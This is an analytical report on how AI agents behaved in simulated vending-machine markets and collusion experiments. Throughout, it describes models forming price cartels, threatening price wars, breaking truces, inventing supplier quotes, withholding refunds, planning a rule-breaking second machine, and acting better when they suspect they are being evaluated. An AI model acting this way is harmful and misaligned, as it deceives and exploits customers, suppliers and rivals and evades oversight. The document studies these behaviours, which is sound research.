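| On 20 bottles each morning | 0.629 |
| As a rebate each evening, if it charged $2.15 all day | 0.609 |

The second row shows that unlimited cheap stock gives the rival no added reason to comply. Each cent off the price adds 20 cents to the rival's earnings on a day it complies, but 60 cents on the day it cheats. Small daily deliveries work better, because the rival cannot build up a stockpile to cheat with. A rebate works best, but the rival has to trust Opus 5 to pay it.

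The threat of a price war has a different weakness, which is that Opus 5 would earn less by carrying it out than by matching a rival's price cut. Suppose both rivals depend on Opus 5 for stock and pay it $1.70 a bottle, while Opus 5 pays $1.50. If one rival drops its price to $2.14, Opus 5 and the other rival can match it. Opus 5 then makes $12.80 a day from its own machine and $8 from the 40 bottles it sells to the rivals, for a total of $20.80. If it carried out its threat and charged $1.69, neither rival could sell a bottle without losing money. Opus 5 would then serve all 60 customers at a profit of 19 cents each and make $11.40 a day.

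A supplier that cares about money would therefore prefer to match, and a rival that understood this could ignore the threat. A supplier that wants to finish first has much less reason to match. Opus 5 gains $12 a day on each rival when everyone charges $2.14, and $11.40 during the price war. The war nearly halves its income but barely slows the growth of its lead. If the July instructions did reward beating the other models, as TechRepublic describes, they made threats like these much more believable than an ordinary wholesaler's.

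The accounts in Inc. Russia and TechRepublic support the claim that Opus 5 made coercive offers, but they do not establish whether the coercion worked. Neither publication reports that Opus 5 started any of the price wars it threatened, or that Kimi K3 or Sol raised a price because of a threat. Even a rival that accepted the discount and charged the required price might have done so because the stock was cheap, not because of the threat.

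Opus 5 also planned to install a second machine, although the rules allowed it only one. On the simplified street, a fourth machine charging the same price would reduce each rival's share from 20 bottles ($13) a day to 15 ($9.75) and raise Opus 5's to 30. Inc. Russia reports the plan but not whether Opus 5 carried it out. The plan and the wholesale business suggest that Opus 5 was looking for ways to change its bargaining position as well as to get better terms from the position it had.

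Opus 5 pushed down the prices it paid by telling suppliers that competitors had quoted less, but it had invented those quotes. A buyer that mentions a real cheaper quote is giving a warning, in Schelling's sense, because it would switch suppliers anyway. Opus 5 had no such alternative, so it was bluffing, but a supplier that could not check the quote could not tell the bluff from a warning. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced on July 25, the day after the arena round, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models.

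### Dividing the market

A price floor is fragile because an agent can take every customer from a rival by charging one cent less. Opus 5 also proposed dividing the market by product category, which avoids this problem. If one machine sells water, another sodas and the third snacks, no two compete for the same sale, so undercutting gains nothing. To cheat, an agent would have to order goods from another's category and stock them in its machine, which takes time and is easy to see. With the market divided, each seller could charge whatever it liked for its own products, so customers might pay more than under a price floor.

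Dividing the categories among the agents is difficult because some are worth more than others. Schelling's two firms faced the same problem. The arena allowed agents to transfer money, so they could have compensated whichever agent received the least valuable share. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 tried to divide the categories, but does not indicate that the others accepted the division.

While negotiating minimum prices, Opus 5 was planning to break its promises by cutting the price of the most profitable items. This was more careful cheating than Sol's. An agent that undercuts only on the few products that bring in the most money gets much of the benefit of a full breach. A rival that checks only some prices may take a while to notice, and may then mistake the cut for an oversight.

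Yao and colleagues could not tell deliberate betrayals from lapses in their resource game. Here, the agent planned to break its promise while still negotiating it, which rules out forgetfulness in this instance.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, but later moved toward similar coordination anyway, including proposals to split products or set price floors. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it consistently over a long run, so ignorance of the law does not explain its behaviour well either.

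### Eleven broken truces

Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 averaged nearly two per simulated year, and Sol averaged one every three years.

These counts of broken agreements do not show how many agreements each agent kept. Opus 5 made many agreements, so it had more to break. If it had made 30 and broken 11, while Sol had made two and broken both, Sol would be the less reliable partner despite its lower count. A rival deciding whether to accept an offer therefore needs to know the rate at which the agent breaks agreements. The count is more useful for estimating how often a rival will lose sales to broken agreements, and by that measure Opus 5 was clearly the worst of the three.

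The figures also depend on what counts as breaking an agreement. When Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14, below what it had promised, Sol treated this as a violation, though most people would say that Sol had already ended the agreement. TechRepublic writes of truces, while Inc. Russia uses a word that covers agreements in general. If only truces count, Sol's original breach of the price floor might not be one of the two breaches attributed to it.

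Finding every breach is also a large job. TechFeed reports 3,000 to 6,000 messages for one run of the single-player test. If an agent's year in the arena is about as long, three agents in six runs produced between 54,000 and 108,000 messages. A breach that the agent announced in an email is much easier to find than one that only involved changing a price. The difference between 11 and two is probably too large to be explained by differences in how easy breaches are to find, but we can learn very little from the difference between two and one.

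### Who made the most money

Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 comes from the single-player test. Andon Labs' public leaderboard for that test lists it as an average over five solo runs, with Sol at $9,619, and the company's September post also charts it among the solo results. Several press accounts report that Opus 5 won the competition. Vending Times writes that it finished with the highest average balance, citing the $11,182 figure, and TechRepublic attributes the same figure to a year of competitive operation.

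In the arena, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed got these figures through RuntimeWire, but TechRepublic, despite its mistake about the $11,182, also reports that Sol won. Opus 5's balance was about 37% lower than when it ran alone, and Sol's was about 23% lower. Lower balances are expected when three machines share a location.

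The $400 difference is too small to show that Sol had the better strategy. There were only six arena runs, and the leaderboard gives the solo averages margins of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,338 for Sol. Opus 5's threats, conditional discounts and broken truces still did not bring it a clear victory over Sol, which it had beaten by more than $1,500 in solo runs.

Over the six arena runs, Opus 5 refunded its customers $8.54 in total, while Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a run, and still won. Opus 5 left customers' emails unanswered even when it owed them money, though it didn't lie to them directly. In one run it reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. Customers in the simulation could not cut a price or withhold stock in return, and Opus 5 treated its obligations to them much as repeated-game theory predicts a player will treat someone who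 cannot retaliate.

Opus 5's rivals could retaliate, so there must be another explanation for why it broke its agreements with them. It may have judged that retaliation would be mild. The first episode gave it some reason to think so, since Sol had undercut the price floor and faced nothing worse than a matched price.

Opus 5's efforts to enforce agreements may have earned it little, partly because the other sellers share the benefits. On the simplified street, a ten-cent discount on 20 bottles a day costs the wholesaler $2 a day. If the discount persuades a rival to keep to a price floor that would otherwise collapse, all three sellers earn $13 a day instead of nothing. The seller that pays for enforcement ends up behind one that lets another seller pay, and further behind one that undercuts the others while they are held to the agreed price. Sol may have benefited in this way, but confirming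 it would require a record of each seller's daily prices.

Second, Opus 5 weakened its own threats by breaking truces. A rival had reason to give in only if it trusted Opus 5 to leave it alone afterwards. Opus 5 broke nearly two truces a year, so it was hard to trust by the later months of a typical run. A rival that expected Opus 5 to undercut it anyway did best to cut its own price first.

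## How other models behaved in the same simulation

In September 2026, two months after Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every run, three newer models competed in Vending-Bench Arena without colluding. According to Andon Labs, one of them, Opus 5's successor Claude Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times but never did. The models that competed between February and June varied more in their behavior. In the table, Fable 5 is also an Anthropic model, Gemini is from Google and Grok is from xAI.

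| Models, 2026 | Proposed agreements | Accepted them | Used supply or payment as leverage | Earned most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | At least GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 sold snacks at a markup to rivals in need | Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in solo runs |
| April: Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7, through supply | GPT-5.5 |
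| May: Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | A rival of Opus 4.8, in one quoted case | Opus 4.8 | Not Opus 4.8, which threatened price wars instead | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both beat Opus 4.8 |
| June: Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 planned to make a rival depend on it for stock | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both beat Fable 5 |
| July: Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Sol and Opus 5 | All three | Opus 5 offered discounts with conditions | Sol, about $7,400 |
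| September: Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | None | None against rivals in Andon Labs' summary | GPT-6 Sol, $10,530 |

### Who proposed cartels and who joined them

In February, Opus 4.6 recruited its rivals by email to coordinate prices. It told one rival that it was already aligning with "Owen Johnson", GPT-5.2's pseudonym, on $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water, and asked that rival to charge similar prices, Inc. reports. Claude World writes that Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors, while TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes coordination with only one. The water price rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

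Mentioning an existing partner was a sensible way to recruit other sellers to a price floor. If customers buy from the cheapest machine, the floor is worth almost nothing while one seller stays outside it, so each seller has reason to check who else has joined before raising its own price.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in five arena runs in June. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share about coordination was more than twice as large, which works out to more than twelve times as many coordination emails. Fable 5 may therefore have started every cartel partly because it emailed its rivals so much more.

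In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. The result suggests a difference between the models, but more runs could overturn it.

GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels in Andon Labs' earlier runs but turned down every invitation in the later ones. In April, when GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the arena, the company noted that it had taken part in cartels and treated this as the one mildly worrying thing about the model's behavior. In June, the company reported that GPT-5.5 never accepted a cartel. That report covers only the five runs with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one. The change might be due to different rivals, different offers, or chance, since there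 were only five later runs.

Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited GPT-5.5 with clean tactics after the April result. That description fits how GPT-5.5 handled suppliers and refunds. It quoted real prices and paid refunds, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and refused refunds. The description fits GPT-5.5's pricing less well, because customers bought drinks at cartel prices.

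### Scarce stock and threats of price wars

Opus 4.6 also made money from its rivals' shortages. Futurism reports that it sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. TechRadar instead reports that Opus 4.6 raised its own KitKat price by 75% when the machine run by OpenAI's model ran out. These may be two accounts of the same episode.

Selling to a rival at a high price is hard bargaining rather than coercion, unless the terms also govern how the rival behaves. It can also be more profitable than leaving the rival's machine empty. On the simplified street, where half of an empty machine's customers go without a drink, a seller makes $16.25 a day if one rival has no stock. If it supplies that rival with 20 bottles a day and both charge $2.15, it makes $13 from its own machine plus the markup on those bottles. Supplying the rival therefore earns more at any markup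 above about 16 cents a bottle.

Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it several simulated months later. This tactic can make a price war profitable. If both rivals pay $1.80 a bottle and Opus 4.6 pays $1.50, it can charge $1.79, take all 60 customers and make $17.40 a day. It would make only $13 a day under the $2.15 agreement, so it would have good reason to carry out a threat to cut its price.

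Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In its reasoning, it wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Fable 5 seems to have understood that a threat to stop deliveries is credible when the rival has nowhere else to buy, as the earlier wholesale example showed. The quoted reasoning is evidence of the plan but doesn't show that the competitor became dependent.

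Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 openly and frequently threatened price wars against agents that did not keep to the agreed price. In one message, it told a rival, Eastport, that it and a partner, Jordan, had far larger reserves and that Eastport "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom." It asked Eastport to restore its prices and promised to keep its own unchanged.

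The message paired its threat with a promise that Eastport could avoid the harm by complying, which a threat needs in order to work. Naming Jordan made a price war more credible, since a second seller would be cutting its prices too. The talk of bleeding out was less convincing, because Andon Labs charges each machine only $2 a day and ends an agent's run only if it fails to pay for more than ten consecutive days. A seller that still had its initial $500 could pay that fee for 250 days without selling anything. Unless Eastport was already nearly out of cash, lost profit was a bigger danger to it than bankruptcy. The message alone doesn't show whether Eastport gave way.

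### September 2026: no cartels, but lies to suppliers

Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 each ran alone six times and competed against each other in four arena games. None of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up on purpose.

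In one solo run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed to have used that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another solo run, it was paying $1.35 a can for soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then falsely told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

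Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, then told another supplier that the first was charging $2.45. It also lied to rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

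The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be luck. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. If both had the same tendency to collude, a split this clean would occur about once in 210 times. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, and a cartel is harder to form when nobody else wants one. But Opus 5.5 also repeatedly rejected the idea in its private reasoning, which a shortage of partners would not explain.

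Opus 5.5 did not collude, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, so whatever kept it from colluding did not make it honest in general. A company that chose it for avoiding cartels would know little about how it would treat the company's suppliers.

The finding that nobody colluded also does not show how high the September prices were. Andon Labs drew its examples from the models' reasoning, notes and emails. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which pricing algorithms reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Agents in the arena could do the same without leaving an incriminating message, so ruling it out would require data on their daily prices and costs.

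GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The wins alone are weak evidence that it was the best player, because one of three equally good models would win at least three of four games about a third of the time. But its solo average of $14,428 was also well above those of the other two models, which makes luck less likely.

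GPT-6 Astra led the solo runs with $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. The highest single-player score therefore did not depend on deceiving suppliers. GPT-6 Astra did not take part in the September arena, so these results do not show how it would respond to a cartel offer or a broken truce.

### Whether coercion paid

Fable 5 came last in June, and Opus 4.8 lost to both of its rivals in May despite its threats. Opus 4.8 would probably have lost even without making threats, because it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and priced Coke well above its competitors even after sales stopped.

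Comparing each model's arena result with its solo result removes some of this difficulty, because a model that is bad at running a machine should do badly in both. Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 alone and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524, yet GPT-5.5 won when they competed. In July, Opus 5 also had a higher solo average than GPT-5.6 Sol but finished slightly behind it in the arena. Opus 5.5, which avoided cartels, made $1,302 less than Grok 4.7 when each ran alone but $164 more in the arena.

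Cartels don't seem to have made the group richer either. In July, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ended their arena runs with about 69% of their combined solo balances. The three September models ended with about 78% of theirs. One possible reason is that a cartel that keeps collapsing brings in little extra money, while its members spend time negotiating and may keep their prices too high after a rival cuts its own.

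These comparisons give no sign that coercion was profitable, but there are too few of them to show that it lost money. The rivals changed each time, and the two Claude models that fell behind both lost to GPT models, which may be better at price competition. A cleaner test would run the same three models many times and prevent one of them from making conditional offers in some of the runs.

### A Harvard study of 20 models

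Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 commercial models, including Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, run a simulated vending machine for a year, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals and could email them. The agents' misconduct included fixing prices and refusing refunds by citing company policies they had invented.

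In one case, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up after one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices, which the first member called a "declaration of war." Soltes says that the agents deliberately chose to collude and to withhold refunds to raise profits.

The agents also paid for the tokens they used, so thinking cost them money. Over time, they went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. The same pressure could affect agreements between sellers, since checking a rival's prices and deciding how to respond also use tokens. An agent might overlook a small breach because investigating it would cost more than the breach did.

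Soltes and Jung did the study with Andon Labs, and the paper is still under peer review. Vending-Bench 2 places its machine by 1421 Bay Street in San Francisco, so the cartel's name suggests that the two projects used much the same simulation. The study involved new researchers and many more models, but any feature of the simulation that encourages misconduct could have affected both sets of results.

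### What the instructions asked for

Soltes and Jung did not tell their agents whether to cut corners. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent is told that its employer will judge it "solely on your bank account balance" after a year. One objection is that an agent given this goal may reasonably see the exercise as a game in which ruthless play is allowed, just as an honest person can lie while playing Diplomacy, a board game about making and betraying alliances. The instruction to do "whatever it takes", which Andon Labs used in earlier runs, strengthens this objection.

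However, people who play Diplomacy have agreed to be lied to. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 describe a job at a vending company, and an employee whose boss cares only about profit still doesn't have permission to fix prices. Companies may well give deployed agents similar goals without thinking to list everything that is forbidden, so it is useful to know how models behave under such instructions.

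The instructions also can't explain the differences between models, because every model received the same ones. In the June runs, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 accepted them and GPT-5.5 refused, all in the same market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* similarly found, in separate pricing experiments, that the tendency to collude was a property of the model and varied widely among models of roughly equal capability.

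The wording of the instructions still matters. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pricing agents were sensitive to a simple prompt telling them to avoid collusion. Andon Labs could repeat the arena runs with one added sentence forbidding illegal agreements. Operators would have a simple remedy if the cartels disappeared. If the cartels continued, the original instructions' focus on profit would be a much weaker excuse for them.

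### Whether the models knew it was a simulation

TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 indicated it knew it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the misconduct, the results may exaggerate how badly these models would treat real customers.

Fable 5's behavior does not fit this explanation well. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although simulated fraud would hurt no one either. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price-fixing agreement because it could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it does. Alternatively, training may teach a model to recognise insurance fraud as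 a crime more reliably than an email about stable prices.

Knowing about the simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules", and it generally seemed to turn down unethical actions out of fear of punishment. But an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. An agent that behaves well only because it expects to be examined might collude once it believes nobody is watching.

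When a model may know it is being tested, its good results are harder to interpret as well as its bad ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have been honest in Vending-Bench partly because it recognized a test. The same doubt applies to Opus 5.5's refusals to collude.

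### Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5

Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models can be true despite Opus 5's conduct in July. The claim compares Opus 5 with Anthropic's other models, and a model can deceive less than its predecessors and still deceive often when deception is profitable. TechFeed relays an article that presents the arena results as a direct challenge to the claim. An open offer to fix prices is collusion rather than deception, at least toward the rival who receives it, but Opus 5's invented supplier quotes and plans to break agreements were clearly deceptive.

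A low average can also hide bad behavior in rare situations. Suppose a model deceives someone in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks but in half of its negotiations with suppliers. If negotiations make up 1% of the tests, its overall rate of deception will be about 0.6%. A developer could truthfully report that figure, yet a company that used the model as a buyer would find it lying in half of its negotiations. To contradict Anthropic's claim directly, Andon Labs would need to show that Opus 5 deceived others more often than earlier Claude models did under the same conditions.

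## Experiments on how agents form and keep collusive agreements

Opus 5 threatened price wars and attached conditions to its discounts, but agreements in the July arena kept breaking down. Other researchers have studied collusion in much simpler markets and games, where it is easier to see why an agreement lasts. Agents in these experiments often colluded without any reported threat or payment.

### Price floors by the third round

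In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers compete by choosing prices. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent had written that they all paid 10 for their stock, "so a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

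That message mentions a price war, but it isn't a threat, because the agent only describes a loss that all the sellers would share.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers who compete until prices fall to cost also end up with identical prices. Whether this was collusion depends on how far the matched prices were above the cost of 10.

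Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Sellers that would all pick the same price anyway have little to negotiate. This similarity can also destroy cooperation, because nobody is in a position to punish a cheat when every agent defects at once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

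Anthropic reports how quickly the price floors formed, but not whether any seller later undercut one or how the others reacted.

### What sellers wrote to one another in an auction

Lech Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* quotes many more of the agents' messages. In each eight-round auction, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, submitted sealed offers, and each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. Mazur told every agent to maximise its total profit and gave it an optional chat tool. Mazur did not suggest coordinating, but did tell each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less careful about the law.

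OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and rated how illegal the conduct was based on the messages, with a maximum score of 10. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with a median of 39% across the 13 models. o3 was also one of the models tested, and it gave its own conduct 7 or more in 51% of games.

These percentages better reflect how often a model tried to form a cartel than how often a cartel held. Mistral Medium 3, for example, received a 10 for repeatedly calling on other sellers to coordinate, which it could have done even if none of them agreed. Different models also played in the same auctions, so a model's score may depend on which other models it played with. All 13 models are now more than a year old.

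In many of the quoted messages, a seller proposes a minimum price and asks the others to confirm it. In some, a seller proposes taking turns. GPT-4o, for example, suggested asking 70 to win the current round while its partner asked 71, then letting the partner win the next. Taking turns works like a side payment made in trades instead of money, because the seller that stands aside expects a trade in return later. The eighth round is the last, so after it sellers have no later turn to offer or withhold.

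When sellers charged too little, the others complained and asked for more commitment. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that one seller's aggressive pricing was hurting them all, and suggested a minimum of 80. Claude Opus 4 asked for "firmer commitment to 85+ asks", and in another auction congratulated its partners on keeping prices high.

Mazur writes that the agents enforced their price floors. In the quoted messages, sellers propose prices and scold one another, but none threatens an undercutter with a price cut, a lost turn or any other penalty. Sellers may still have punished undercutters, because Mazur quotes only a selection of the messages and a seller could have retaliated by lowering its next asking price without writing anything.

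In some auctions, Mazur prevented sellers from messaging each other, and some sellers made deals with buyers instead. DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 and said that it would ask 14, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 32. The high bid and low ask helped the pair trade ahead of their rivals at a price that suited both, and the other traders lost out. The trick depends on trades clearing at the midpoint, which Mazur concedes is unrealistic.

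### Whether talking raises prices

Letting firms communicate does not necessarily make a cartel more profitable. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, studied a two-seller market using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Brazilian model, Sabiá-3. Each firm pays $2 a unit and sells 1,400 − 200*p* + 100*r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If each firm maximises its own profit, each charges $6 and earns $3,200 a round. If they act together as a monopolist, each charges $8 and earns $3,600.

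Cheating brings a smaller gain here than on the drinks street. A firm that breaks an $8 agreement does best by charging $6.50, which earns it $4,050 for one round, 12.5% more than complying. On the drinks street, the seller that undercut the $2.15 floor nearly tripled its daily profit.

The table compares agents that could exchange messages with agents that could not. All of them had been encouraged to explore different prices.

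| Model and language of instructions | Median prices, no messages | Median prices, messages | Average profit per firm, no messages | Average profit per firm, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | $7.30 and $7.30 | $6.79 and $6.82 | $3,371 | $3,085 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | $8.30 and $8.30 | $4.95 and $5.44 | $3,557 | $2,729 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.01 and $8.90 | $7.02 and $7.21 | $3,311 | $3,099 |

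Without messages, every median price was above the competitive level of $6. With messages, five of the six medians were lower, and all three pairs earned less than the $3,200 they would have made by competing at $6. Neves and Bussmann write that Gemini did better in Portuguese than in English when the agents could exchange messages, but their table shows the opposite.

The conversations suggest one reason. The English-speaking Gemini agents discussed collusion repeatedly but also kept telling each other that explicit collusion was not an option. They agreed to raise prices by only 5 to 10 cents at a time. When one asked how much deviation the other would tolerate, the other said up to 15 cents, as long as the firm that deviated explained itself in the next round. Prices took about 150 rounds to settle, longer than without messages.

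The size of these differences is uncertain because Neves and Bussmann present single representative runs, and language models can behave quite differently between runs. The results are still a reason not to treat a message channel as the cause of high prices. Anthropic's agents used theirs to agree on a price floor within three rounds, while these older models mostly used theirs to be cautious.

### Fear of a price war

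The central finding of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was that agents can reach high prices without exchanging messages. Two agents set prices repeatedly and could communicate only through those prices. Each was told to pursue long-term profit, but not that its competitor was also a computer program. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose further when the instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit than when they mentioned that a lower price would sell more.

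Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars helped keep prices up. They reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with text from another session that advised avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. They changed only the reasoning, so this is good evidence that the concern affected the agent's behavior.

They also found that after one firm set low prices, the other tended to set low prices for several periods, as the theory of collusion predicts. Later work has weakened this second piece of evidence, because firms that never punish anyone also respond to their rivals' prices. In Neves and Bussmann's market, a firm that cares only about the current round should lower its price by 25 cents when its rival's price falls by a dollar.

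Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment more directly. They copied a running market and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period. Both versions used the same random draws, so apart from some noise in the models, only the cut could change the rival's behavior. They counted the rival's response as punishment only if it was larger than a firm maximising its current profit would choose and the cut was not clearly profitable.

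Of nine language models that set prices without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched a rival's 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, so willingness to punish was not enough to produce a cartel. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some of the other models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. In a separate trading game, Tran and Yu let agents based on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, send one message per period. Most messages proposed acting together, none contained a threat, and no agent responded when another defected.

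Tran and Yu also trained some copies of a very small model against a rival that always matched their last price, and others against a rival that often undercut them. When two copies with the same training then competed, both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the pairs trained against the matching rival, the other firm did not respond to a 10% price cut, and the cut was profitable. These agents had learned to avoid price cuts that would be punished but had not learned to punish them, and neither discovered that the other would not retaliate. In the pairs trained against the undercutting rival, the other firm matched the cut, which made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

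Fear of punishment can keep prices high even when no agent would carry it out. This fits Fish and colleagues' finding about reasoning, although Tran and Yu did not test the GPT-4 agents used in the original study. In their August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 also reached high prices. Tran and Yu used the same basic set-up, but with fewer periods and only one of the two sets of instructions, and found that GPT-5.2 rarely did. How often current models reach such prices without communicating is still unsettled.

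### Accepting a secret advantage

Agents can also collude against other players rather than customers. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered one of four players a secret tool, either a message channel or a series of strategic hints, that it could share with a partner of its choice. The standard offer described the tool as unfair to the other players. If the first player accepted, its chosen partner received an invitation, and the tool was switched on only if the partner also accepted. Refusing carried no penalty.

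The experiments used two games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and the loser of a challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also "zap" a neighbor, freezing it for five steps.

Zeng and Rudzicz offered twelve models two tools, a channel and hints, and described them as unfair. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When the same tools were described neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. The researchers report a similar dependence on wording in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude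 Sonnet 5. An outsider who wants to recruit an agent has no reason to describe the offer as unfair.

A partner's refusal could stop an alliance even when the first agent was willing. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but only 3% of its offers led to an alliance because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner, and Claude usually refused. Explicit ethical warnings reduced acceptance to between 0% and 16% in most of the larger models, but three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half of the time.

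Zeng and Rudzicz measured the consequences only with those four small models. In Liar's Bar, the secret channel reduced the rate at which allies challenged claims from 97.6% to 30.7%, and the allies' average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. About 74% of their secret messages contained a promise not to challenge each other, and about 80% revealed their cards. In Cleanup, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning and zapping, and their scores largely stopped rising while the allies kept earning. This may be because the allies kept freezing them.

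The alliances harmed players who did not know about them. The allies had little need to threaten each other, because each gained from the other's help and outsiders could not offer either of them a better deal. The hints explicitly told the allies not to challenge each other, so they were following collusive advice more than inventing their own agreement.

### Present incentives and shared history

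Agents may keep colluding because it still benefits them or because they have become used to it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) separated these explanations by letting collusion form and then changing one condition at a time.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of code for bugs and then decide whether to accept the other's conclusion. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. Each log is at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents can send only 200 characters at a time for two rounds, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. However, an agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict correctly reflects whether its partner was right, which usually favors accepting.

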